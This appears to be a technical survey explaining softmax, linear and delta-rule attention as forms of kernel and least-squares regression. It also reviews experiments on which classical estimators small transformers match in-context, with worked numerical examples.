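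Suppose a query and three keys all have length 1, the query–key products are 1, 0.5 and −1, and the values are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing the products by a squared bandwidth of 0.5 gives attention scores of 2, 1 and −2. Exponentiating and normalizing these gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the output is about 1.31. The squared distances from the query are 0, 1 and 4, and the Gaussian kernel gives $1$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$, which normalize to the same three weights.

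The usual temperature of $\sqrt d$ corresponds to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$, as Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*. For keys with 64 entries, the bandwidth is about 2.8. Queries and keys of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the largest possible weight would be only 28% above the smallest. A layer that uses them needs a much lower temperature to single out any token.

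### What changes when key lengths vary

When the keys differ in length, softmax attention is still Gaussian kernel regression, but each observation has an extra weight of $e^{\|k_i\|^2/(2h^2)}$. Longer keys therefore count more, as if they had appeared more often in the data.

In the example, doubling the length of the second key raises its product with the query from 0.5 to 1. Softmax attention then gives the first two keys equal weights of about 0.50, and the output rises to 1.52. But the first key coincides with the query and the second is now at a squared distance of 3, so Gaussian kernel regression would give them weights of 0.94 and 0.05, with an output of 1.10. Craig and colleagues also point out that attention depends on the origin. Adding the same vector to every query and key changes the attention weights but none of the distances.

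Some engineers normalize queries and keys to make large transformers more stable to train. In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) argue that the identity justifies this practice, since normalization makes softmax attention a proper locally constant regression. Their derivation shows when the layer averages by distance, but it doesn't show that this makes training more stable. Normalization also limits the size of the scores, which could help stability by itself.

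Only the keys need equal lengths for the identity to hold. Doubling a query's length doubles all its scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a layer with unnormalized queries can use a different bandwidth for each token.

A network can also reproduce the Gaussian kernel for keys of any norm if its earlier layers supply the missing term. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove this by construction, appending all squares and pairwise products of the input's entries to the vector that attention receives. This allows any quadratic measure of distance. For ordinary Euclidean distance, it is enough to append $-\|k_i\|^2/2$ to each key and 1 to the query.

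### How training sets the bandwidth

Bandwidth trades bias against variance. A narrow window relies on few observations and passes on their noise, while a wide one adds bias by including observations from places where the function may be different. In the original example, a squared bandwidth of 0.1 gives an output of 1.01, almost exactly the value at the nearest key, and a squared bandwidth of 5 gives 2.13, close to the plain average of 2.33.

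A rough calculation shows that the best window is narrower for functions that change quickly and wider when there is more noise or less data. If the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, averaging within a radius $h$ gives a bias of at most about $Lh$. With $n$ observations spread over $d$ dimensions, the number within that radius is roughly proportional to $nh^d$, so the variance is about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$ for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Squared bias plus variance is then at most about $L^2h^2 + \sigma^2/(nh^d)$, which is smallest when $h^{d+2}$ is proportional to $\sigma^2/(nL^2)$.

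Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) prove in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that the best weights for a single softmax attention layer follow this pattern. Each training prompt contains $n$ noisy examples of a random function and one new input whose output the layer must predict. The layer scores each example by $x_i^\top Mx$, where $M$ is a learned matrix. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the best $M$ is $w$ times the identity matrix, where the number $w$ plays the role of $1/h^2$. They prove upper and lower bounds on $w$ that both increase with $nL^2/\sigma^2$. For functions made of two linear pieces in five dimensions, multiplying that ratio by 100 raises the lower bound by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by a factor of 3.7.

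In the simulations, as predicted, $M$ grew more during training for steeper functions, more slowly with more noise, and faster with more examples. A layer trained on linear functions of steepness 1 predicted cosine functions of the same steepness well, but layers trained on cosine functions ten times steeper or ten times flatter did much worse. In this setting, the layer seems to learn how fast its target varies and little else about the target's shape.

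A statistician can choose a new bandwidth for each dataset, usually by testing several on held-out data. The layer that Collins and colleagues study keeps the bandwidth it learned in training, so it fails on tasks with a different smoothness.

A similar problem arises when language models process long texts. Suppose one key matches the query exactly, all the others are perpendicular to it, and the squared bandwidth is again 0.5. The matching key gets 45% of the weight among 10 tokens but only 0.7% among 1,000. Santos and colleagues note that some recent models adjust the bandwidth to the length of the text to counter this dilution.

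### Sparse attention as regression with compact kernels

Another remedy is to use a compact kernel, which gives zero weight to keys beyond some distance. Statisticians have long used such kernels. One example is the Epanechnikov kernel, which is $1 - \|u\|^2/h^2$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. For unit-length queries and keys, the squared distance is $2 - 2q^\top k_i$, so the weight is a linear function of the attention score, cut off at zero. Santos and colleagues show that this is the same as an existing variant of attention that replaces the exponential with such a cut-off. However, if no key lies within $h$ of the query, all the weights are zero and the average is undefined.

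Sparsemax, another existing variant, avoids this problem. It subtracts a threshold $\theta$ from every score $q^\top k_i/\tau$, sets negative results to zero, and chooses $\theta$ so that the resulting weights sum to one. Santos and colleagues prove that this is Epanechnikov regression with a separate bandwidth for each query, $h^2 = 2 - 2\tau\theta$. In the example, with the temperature raised to 1, the scores are 1, 0.5 and −1. The threshold is 0.25, the squared bandwidth is 1.5, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax at the same temperature gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

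Raising the Epanechnikov kernel to a power $r$ gives a family of kernels that correspond to the attention functions called entmax. Powers of 2 and 3 give the standard biweight and triweight kernels, and softmax is the limit as $r$ grows. Attention that weights the $k$ highest-scoring tokens equally and ignores the rest is nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the $k$ closest observations.

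Under this correspondence, choosing an attention function means choosing a kernel and bandwidth, a problem statisticians have studied for decades. The correspondence does not determine which kernel suits language. Santos and colleagues trained small language models with different kernels, and most of the kernels gave about the same loss once the models had 12 layers.

### Linear attention as a single gradient step

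Softmax attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by using the product $q^\top k_i$ itself in place of its exponential. Its output is

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = M_t\,q, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + v_tk_t^\top.$$

The fixed-size matrix $M_t$ summarizes all the keys and values so far, and each new token adds one term to it. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the output is no longer an average. The classical counterpart of linear attention is linear regression. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) classifies linear attention as parametric, because it summarizes the data in a fixed set of numbers, and softmax attention as nonparametric, because it keeps all the data.

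To derive linear attention from regression, treat the keys as inputs and the values as outcomes, and look for a matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^t \|v_i - Mk_i\|^2.$$

The gradient is $\sum_i (Mk_i - v_i)k_i^\top$, which at $M = 0$ equals $-\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$. One gradient step of size 1 from zero therefore gives exactly the matrix $M_t$ of linear attention. This identity follows from the architecture and holds for any keys and values, regardless of what the network has learned.

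Stopping after one step is an extreme form of early stopping. The full least-squares solution is

$$M_{\text{LS}} = \Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

and linear attention omits the inverse. In a direction where $\sum_i k_ik_i^\top$ has eigenvalue $s$, linear attention multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $s$. This shrinkage factor can be far above 1, so the layer can amplify a coefficient instead of shrinking it. The two methods agree only if every eigenvalue is 1, which requires the keys to be uncorrelated and correctly scaled.

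Suppose the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with values 1 and 3. Linear attention stores $1\cdot(1,0) + 3\cdot(0.6,0.8) = (2.8, 2.4)$. Querying with the first key returns 2.8 instead of 1, because the keys have an inner product of 0.6 and the second value therefore adds $0.6\cdot 3 = 1.8$. Querying with the second key returns 3.6 instead of 3. Least squares stores $(1, 3)$ and returns both values correctly. If the first pair appeared ten times, linear attention would return 11.8 for the first key, while least squares would still return 1. This growth with the length of the text makes training unstable. The usual remedy is to normalize the output, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a rough replacement for the missing inverse.

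Wang and colleagues tested whether correlated keys limit recall. They trained single-layer models to read a sequence of paired tokens and then recall the partner of a given token. With 64-dimensional keys and 64 distinct pairs, linear attention solved the task at every sequence length, since 64 keys can all be perpendicular to each other. With 128 pairs, the keys cannot all be perpendicular, and linear attention made errors, but a layer that computed the full least-squares solution still succeeded.

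Softmax attention also does not correct for overlap among keys. If the second key in the earlier example appeared ten times, the output would rise from 1.31 to 1.79, even though the first key still matches the query exactly and has a value of 1. Kernel ridge regression would correct for the repetition. *Cubit* (2026) explains that kernel ridge regression solves one system of equations for all the keys together, whereas attention computes its weights separately for each query.

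### The delta rule as least mean squares

A layer can come closer to least squares without inverting a matrix by correcting its memory after each token. The delta rule compares the new value with the one that the current memory would return, and adds a fraction $\beta_t$ of the error:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is one gradient step on the squared error of only the latest pair. Signal-processing engineers call it the least-mean-squares algorithm, which *Depth Memory* (2026) traces to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. The language-model layer DeltaNet uses exactly this update. The update is one-pass SGD, described earlier as a training method, but here it runs inside the layer while the model reads.

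In the two-key example with $\beta_t = 1$, the memory after the first pair is $(1, 0)$. It returns 0.6 for the second key, an error of 2.4, so the update gives $(2.44, 1.92)$. The second key now returns exactly 3. The first returns 2.44, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than linear attention's 2.8. Presenting the first pair ten times in a row before the second would give the same result, because the error on the first pair is zero after the first time.

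*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) proves a more general advantage. Suppose every value is exactly $M^*k_t$ for some fixed matrix $M^*$, and the keys have length 1. With $\Delta_t = M^* - M_t$, the delta rule gives

$$\|\Delta_t\|_F^2 = \|\Delta_{t-1}\|_F^2 - \beta_t(2-\beta_t)\,\|\Delta_{t-1}k_t\|^2.$$

For $\beta_t$ between 0 and 2, the total error therefore never grows. In the example it falls from 10 to 9 and then to 3.24. Linear attention lacks this guarantee because its error can grow with every repeated key. The delta rule also loses the guarantee when the values are noisy or the relationship changes during the text.

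When $\beta_t$ is between 1 and 2, the update overshoots and reverses the sign of the error. This seems wasteful for regression, but *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that sign reversals let such layers track changing states that they otherwise could not. The best $\beta_t$ for regression may therefore not be the best for a language model.

Later layers add forgetting. Adding a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda_t$ to the squared error multiplies the old memory by $1 - \beta_t\lambda_t$ before each correction, as weight decay does to a network's weights. Wang and colleagues show that Gated DeltaNet is this algorithm with rescaled values, though its designers derived it differently. Kimi Delta Attention, a more recent layer described in *KDA+* (2026), uses a separate decay factor for each entry of the key, so it can forget some features faster than others.

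### Three choices that define a layer

Wang and colleagues combine these results in a framework they call test-time regression. Each layer fits a function from keys to values and applies it to the query. "Test time" means that this fit happens while the model reads its input, after training. Three choices define the layer: how much weight each key–value pair gets, which functions the fit can use, and which algorithm performs the fit.

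| Layer | Weights | Functions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, equal-length keys | By similarity to the query | Constant near the query | Exact solution |
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step on all pairs |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | Lower for older pairs | Linear | One gradient step on all pairs |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per new pair |
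| Gated DeltaNet | Equal, with a ridge penalty | Linear | One gradient step per new pair |
| Mesa layer | Equal | Linear | Exact solution, updated recursively |

An experiment without learned parameters shows why the weights matter. Wang and colleagues generated a sequence of 256 correlated vectors whose behaviour changed after the first quarter, and each layer had to predict the next vector. Linear attention did worst. Least squares with equal weights kept a high error after the change because it could not discount the old data, while softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new queries.

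The framework also identifies untried combinations, and researchers have built new layers by choosing better estimators. But it can describe so many layers that fitting one into the table is weak evidence about why that layer works. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studies layers that update a small network by gradient steps as they process the input. The usual interpretation is that these layers memorize a mapping from keys to values, but the paper reports several behaviours that contradict this and shows that a broad class of such layers can be rewritten as a learned form of linear attention. So a layer can have the formula of a regression algorithm even if accurate regression is not what makes it useful.

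### What the single-layer identities leave out

In classical kernel regression, the inputs and outcomes are given and the statistician chooses the kernel. A transformer learns the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, so both the dataset and the measure of similarity in the regression are learned. The identity alone therefore has little predictive content. For any single query and any set of positive weights, there are two-dimensional keys of equal length that produce those weights. Which tokens get weight depends on the learned matrices, which the identity does not describe.

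Queries and keys also come from different matrices, so a token's query need not be close to its own key. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes attention as a kernel smoother that training tunes to its task. In its example sentence, "it" takes most of its information from "cat". The two words are close only in that the network has learned to match them.

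Learned similarity can be a large advantage. Craig and colleagues emphasize that attention learns from the outcomes which features matter, while ordinary kernel regression uses only distances between inputs. In high dimensions, few observations lie near any query, so kernel regression needs enormous datasets. Collins and colleagues prove that, for linear functions that depend on only a few directions, the best attention layer ignores the other directions. The proof requires either noiseless data or only two examples per prompt, but in their simulations the layer also learned the relevant directions with noise, 50 examples and some nonlinear functions.

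The statistical guarantees for kernel regression also assume that the keys are independent draws from one distribution and that each value is a fixed function of its key plus noise with mean zero, as Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) state in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*. Tokens in a text are not independent draws. After the first layer, each key also contains information from other tokens, and the value is computed from the same vector as the key rather than measured separately. The algebra still holds for such data, but the results about bias, variance and the best bandwidth may not.

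Like ridge regression, the formulas for softmax and linear attention ignore order. Language depends on order, so other parts of the network must supply it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "Hakuna Matata". If the key and value both come from the same token, looking up "Hakuna" can only return information about "Hakuna". To predict "Matata", the layer must pair each token's value with the key of the token before it. Their recall models formed these pairs with a small extra operation that gave the layer access to the previous token, and the regression would not have succeeded without them.

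A transformer also runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and stacks dozens of layers with other nonlinear operations between them. Each layer changes the vectors from which the next one computes its keys, so later layers perform kernel regression on data that earlier layers have transformed. Collins and colleagues say this is why they analyze only one layer. An exact description of each attention layer therefore does not explain what the whole network computes.

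## Small transformers built or trained to do regression in the prompt

The identities for a single attention layer hold for any queries, keys and values, so how a transformer uses the examples in its prompt depends on the weights that produce these vectors. Some researchers construct weights that make a transformer compute a known estimator. Others train small transformers only on regression problems and compare them with classical estimators. In both cases, each prompt is a small regression dataset followed by a query input, and the true coefficients usually change from prompt to prompt.

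### Weights that perform one gradient step

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It uses linear attention, which equals one gradient step from zero if the keys are the inputs and the values are the outcomes. The construction supplies weights that put them there. Each example is one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_\star, 0)$. The key, query and value matrices, and a matrix $P$ that multiplies the layer's output, are

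$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I.$$

The layer then adds the following vector to each token $e_j$:

$$P\sum_{i=1}^n (W_Ve_i)(W_Ke_i)^\top W_Qe_j = \Big(0,\; -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i^\top x_j\Big).$$

Its second entry is minus the prediction at $x_j$ after one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2$. (To start from coefficients $W_0$ other than zero, one puts $W_0$ in the lower-left block of $W_V$ and $-W_0x_\star$ in the query token's second entry.)

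Suppose the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the query is 3 and the step size is 0.4. The keys are then 1 and 2, and the values are −2 and −4. The attention sum is $-2\cdot1\cdot3 - 4\cdot2\cdot3 = -30$, which $P$ multiplies by $0.4/2 = 0.2$ to give −6. The query token changes from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, -6)$, and flipping the sign of the second entry gives the prediction 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction. The slope of the loss at zero is $-(1\cdot2 + 2\cdot4)/2 = -5$, so the step moves the coefficient from 0 to 2, and $2\cdot3 = 6$.

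One step reaches the exact answer here only because the step size, 0.4, is the inverse of the loss's curvature, 2.5, which equals the average squared input. The step size is part of the layer's weights, so it cannot change with the prompt. Given the examples $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$, which lie on the same line, the layer predicts 24.

Each additional layer takes another step. Each layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each outcome with its residual, the part that the new coefficients leave unexplained, and the next layer takes its step on these residuals. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction is 1.5 after one layer and 2.625 after two, and it approaches 6 as more layers are added.

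### The best that one linear layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for random linear tasks, one layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, credit three papers with the closely related theorem that the weights with the lowest expected error perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix instead of a single step size.

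That matrix is easy to calculate in the Gaussian case. Let the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, the noise have variance $\sigma^2$, and the true coefficients be independent with mean zero and variance 1. The best matrix is then

$$\Big[\big(1 + \tfrac1n\big)\Lambda + \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + \sigma^2}{n}\,I\Big]^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the total variance of the inputs. Ridge regression with the best penalty multiplies the same vector, $X^\top y/n$, by $\big[X^\top X/n + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}I\big]^{-1}$. So the optimal layer is close to ridge, except that it uses the average covariance of its training prompts where ridge uses the covariance of the prompt at hand. The additional penalty $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/n$ compensates for the mismatch between the two.

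The substitution makes predictions much less accurate when prompts are short. With eight uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25, the best single linear attention layer leaves 37% of the signal's variance unexplained, compared with 3.6% for least squares. A transformer that matches least squares on such prompts must therefore compute something that one such layer cannot.

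### Constructions with standard layers

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, work with the full architecture, including softmax attention and the feedforward blocks that process each token separately. They show that a single layer can move numbers between tokens, multiply small matrices, divide, or form linear combinations. A sequence of such layers can compute a gradient step on one example, with or without a ridge penalty. The step needs a fixed number of layers and a token vector whose length is proportional to the number of inputs, $d$.

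Their second construction aims at the exact ridge solution. Inverting a matrix is hard for a transformer, but the Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse one example at a time:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

Starting from $A = \lambda I$ and applying the formula once per example gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. Multiplying by $X^\top y = 10$ gives a coefficient of 1.67 and a prediction of 5 at the query. The tokens must hold a whole matrix, so their length grows with $d^2$. The theorem covers one update, and a full solution needs a new group of layers for each example.

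Softmax attention turns out to suit classification. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, code the labels as $\pm1$, set $z_i = y_ix_i$ and use the exponential loss $\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$, a close relative of the logistic loss. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives

$$-\sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\,z_i.$$

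This is the negative of a softmax-weighted average of the examples, where the examples that the current $\theta$ classifies worst get the largest weights. An attention layer with $\theta$ in its query can compute it exactly, so each layer performs one step of what the paper calls normalized gradient descent. If a linear classifier can separate the examples, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the largest-margin solution as the number of layers grows.

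Zhang and Cao also prove that training finds such weights, but in a favourable setup. They train one layer to reproduce a single step of gradient descent and then apply that layer repeatedly. Ordinary training gives the model only the correct label of the query, with no target for the intermediate steps.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, analyze a single softmax layer that sorts inputs into several classes. Write each label $y_i$ as a vector with a 1 for its class and zeros elsewhere. For inputs of length 1, their construction produces the logits

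$$c\,\sum_i \frac{e^{x_i^\top x_\star/h^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_\star/h^2}}\;y_i.$$

The sum is the kernel regression estimate of each class's share near the query. If two classes have shares of 70% and 30%, multiplying by $c = 5$ gives logits of 3.5 and 1.5, and the predicted probability of the first class is 88%. Dragutinović and colleagues derive the same formula as one gradient step on the features of a Gaussian kernel, with a step size that falls when many examples lie near the query. They found that trained layers behaved like the construction. Softmax attention outperformed linear attention on hard versions of the task, and both the kernel's shape and the adaptive step size contributed to the improvement. "Kernel regression" and "a kernel gradient step" describe the same formula here, so no experiment on the layer's outputs could favour either description.

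### Which estimator do trained transformers match?

Garg and colleagues started the experiments on trained models in 2022. According to *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), transformers trained on linear functions or decision trees were competitive with algorithms designed for each task, which for linear functions means least squares. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of a similar method, because two predictors can have the same average error and still give different predictions for individual queries.

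Akyürek and colleagues measured how far a transformer's predictions differ from those of standard regression methods. They trained a 16-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on noise-free prompts containing up to 40 examples, each with eight input variables. For almost any number of examples, the normalized squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01. Nearest neighbours, a single gradient step and one pass of SGD all matched the transformer's predictions less closely. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the transformer's predictions were close to those of the shortest one.

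They then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and varied the variance $\tau^2$ of the true coefficients. In every case, the ridge penalty that best described the transformer was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the value at which ridge regression gives the posterior mean. The test is demanding because Bayesian theory fixes this penalty in advance.

Without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Ridge is not optimal for noise-free data, so the two- to four-layer models were probably closest to it because their computation was limited. But early-stopped gradient descent also resembles ridge, and the comparison included one gradient step but not several. These models may therefore have run a few steps of gradient descent rather than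 computed ridge.

The evidence is strongest for a single linear attention layer, because von Oswald and colleagues could compare its weights as well as its outputs. They trained the layer on noise-free prompts with ten inputs and ten examples, and tuned the step size of the layer they had constructed on 10,000 tasks. The trained and constructed layers had the same loss and nearly identical predictions. After a rescaling that does not change what the layer computes, averaging their weights gave a layer that performed just as well. The trained matrices also look like the constructed ones when plotted.

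Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow \Big(I - \gamma\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)x_j.$$

In a direction where $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ has eigenvalue $s$, this changes the eigenvalue to $s(1-\gamma s)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. A single step size then suits both directions much better, which removes part of plain gradient descent's disadvantage. The match is less convincing for a five-layer model than for a one-layer model, because it required ten fitted parameters and averaging the weights no longer worked. Adding softmax and the usual normalization layers weakened the agreement further.

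These experiments also place each input and its outcome in the same token, which does not happen in ordinary text. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, they could train a two-layer model only with softmax in the first layer. The model reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the model's accuracy jumped, its first layer became sensitive to the next token, which suggests that the layer was merging each input with its outcome.

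### When more layers help

The formula for the best single layer uses the average covariance of the training prompts. With more layers, a model can take further gradient steps and respond to the covariance of the current prompt. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, remove this benefit of depth to look for others. They study extremely long prompts, in which the two covariances coincide, and increase the noise to keep the task difficult. They also fix the total number of summary statistics that a model can extract from the prompt, regardless of its number of layers.

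Under these conditions, depth does not help if the true coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution. Measuring part of a Gaussian vector reduces the remaining uncertainty by the same amount whatever the result. One can therefore choose all the measurements in advance and make them in one layer.

Depth does help when the coefficients have a tree structure. Suppose each input direction is a node in a binary tree, and each task is a path from the root to a leaf. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 directions, but only ten matter for any one task. The measurement at the root shows which half of the tree contains the rest of the path, the next measurement narrows it to a quarter, and so on. A one-layer model must choose all ten measurements before seeing any result, while a ten-layer model can make one measurement per layer and use each result to choose the next, a strategy statisticians call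 sequential experimental design.

Trained linear-attention transformers matched the theory's quantitative predictions. Raj and Reddy also altered the keys in intermediate layers and confirmed that the information gathered so far controls what later layers extract. Their result implies that the standard testbed cannot show this advantage of deep models, because it uses Gaussian coefficients, which are convenient in that the best estimator has a formula.

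### When the training tasks are few

Akyürek and colleagues drew new coefficients for every prompt, so their models saw an unlimited variety of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, restricted that variety. They drew $M$ coefficient vectors once from a Gaussian distribution, and every training prompt used one of them with new inputs and noise. The best possible predictor for such training data is the posterior mean under a prior that allows only those $M$ vectors:

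$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^M p_m\,w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - x_j^\top w^{(m)}\big)^2\Big).$$

This estimator identifies which training task the prompt resembles, and its estimate can't fall outside the range of those tasks. If the only training slopes were 1 and −1, it would estimate a slope of 1 from the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and predict 3 at the query. Ridge with the same noise variance of 0.25 predicts 5.7.

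The transformers in this experiment had eight layers, and the prompts had eight inputs and 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the formula above and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge much faster than the formula does as $M$ grows. They therefore did better on new tasks than the optimal predictor for their training data, but slightly worse on the training tasks.

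Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task to see where further training would lead. More prompts brought the models closer to the finite-task estimator when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge when it was above. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and more layers or longer token vectors raised it.

Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference therefore depends on the choice of prior. The behavior of models trained on more diverse tasks is well described by Bayesian inference with the wider distribution the tasks came from as the prior, but not with the training tasks themselves, even though the narrower prior would have given a lower training loss.

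Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why training stops short of the optimum. They describe a transformer's output as a weighted average of the finite-task estimator, which they call the memorizing predictor, and the estimator based on the wider distribution, which they call the generalizing predictor. The weight on the memorizing predictor rises with its advantage in training loss and falls with its complexity. The advantage has a larger effect on the weight when there is more training data. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex, because the model has to store them all.

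They tested this on regression, on classification, and on predicting the colour of the next ball from an urn after seeing earlier draws. In the urn task, the generalizing predictor is exactly add-one smoothing, and the memorizing predictor estimates which training urn the balls came from. With three fitted parameters and no access to the networks' weights, the account predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions not used for the fit.

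The same trade-off explains transient generalization, in which a model trained on an intermediate number of tasks first handles new tasks well, then loses the ability as it memorizes. The account also predicts that the time until this loss grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the experimental results matched the prediction. Showing that the network contains two separate algorithms would require examining its internals, since a good fit to a weighted average of outputs is not enough to establish this.

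### Tests against exactly known posteriors

Most regression experiments compare only a model's average prediction with the posterior mean. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares whole distributions, on tasks where the posterior can be computed exactly and there are too many possibilities to memorize. In one task, each prompt reveals a one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After $k$ pairs, the correct forecast gives equal probability to each of the $20-k$ unused symbols. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, and training used 100,000.

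A transformer with 2.7 million parameters made forecasts very close to the correct ones, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0008. On an average prompt, the probability it gave to any set of outcomes was off by at most 2.7 percentage points. In a second task, the model had to track a hidden state that changed over time, and the divergence was 0.0001. The paper calls this exact inference, but "very accurate" is a safer description.

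Architecture mattered for some tasks. When the task was to recall a given symbol's partner from 16 pairs listed in the prompt, the transformer was right every time. Mamba, a recurrent model with a selective memory, scored 97.8% after longer training. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.5%, no better than chance.

All of these tasks fix the type of rule in advance. Dalal and colleagues made the type uncertain as well. In their first task, half the prompts use a rotation of 16 symbols, in which every symbol moves the same number of places, and half use an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. Rotations are so rare among pairings that three examples consistent with a rotation raise the probability that the prompt uses one from 50% to 99.5%. A transformer trained with the numbers 0 to 15 as symbols followed this calculation fairly well. The uncertainty in its forecasts differed from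 the correct amount by 0.12 bits on average.

They then relabelled the symbols at random in every prompt and gave the new order at the start. Relabelling changes nothing for a Bayesian, but the transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and increasing the model from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters did not help. Relabelling caused no problem when it was the same in every prompt, or when it was random but the rule involved no arithmetic, such as a rule that always returns the original symbol when applied twice. In separate tests, a model could learn to read the stated order perfectly, so the failure came from combining that order with arithmetic. The transformers had learned accurate posteriors for the tasks they were trained on, but not a version of Bayes' rule that works for any symbols.

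### How to tell apart algorithms that agree

Exact ridge regression, a long run of gradient descent and the Sherman–Morrison updates all give nearly the same predictions on prompts like those in training, so a transformer's predictions on such prompts can't show which method it uses. The methods differ on unusual prompts and in their intermediate steps.

Rescaling the inputs distinguishes least squares from a gradient step of fixed size. Least squares gives the same predictions when all the inputs and the query double, whereas the one-layer construction overshoots, as in the prediction of 24 above. The trained linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues got worse on rescaled inputs just as the gradient step did. This shared failure is better evidence that the layer takes a gradient step than shared success would be, because an accurate rival algorithm would not have failed. Deeper models that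 reuse one layer also kept matching GD++ on unfamiliar inputs, but models with different weights in each layer matched it less well far from the training range.

Transformers and classical algorithms that agree closely on typical prompts can still differ on deliberately misleading ones. Zhang and Cao cite a 2024 study by Anwar and colleagues of prompts altered to make a transformer's regression fail. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and between transformers trained from different random starting weights. Training therefore does not seem to produce the same algorithm every time.

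Longer prompts can be used to test whether a model iterates with a fixed step size. If attention sums over the examples without normalizing, the eigenvalue $s$ in gradient descent's error factor, $1 - \eta s$, grows with the number of examples. With $\eta = 0.01$, inputs of variance 1 and 100 examples, the factor is close to zero. With 1,000 examples it is about −9, so each layer makes the error nine times larger. An exact solver would only benefit from the extra examples. Kang and colleagues found that transformers without attention normalization failed on prompts longer than those in training, while normalized ones stayed stable. Even in normalized models, the error in solving the regression grew with prompt length and shrank with more layers, as one would expect from an iterative method with a limited number of steps.

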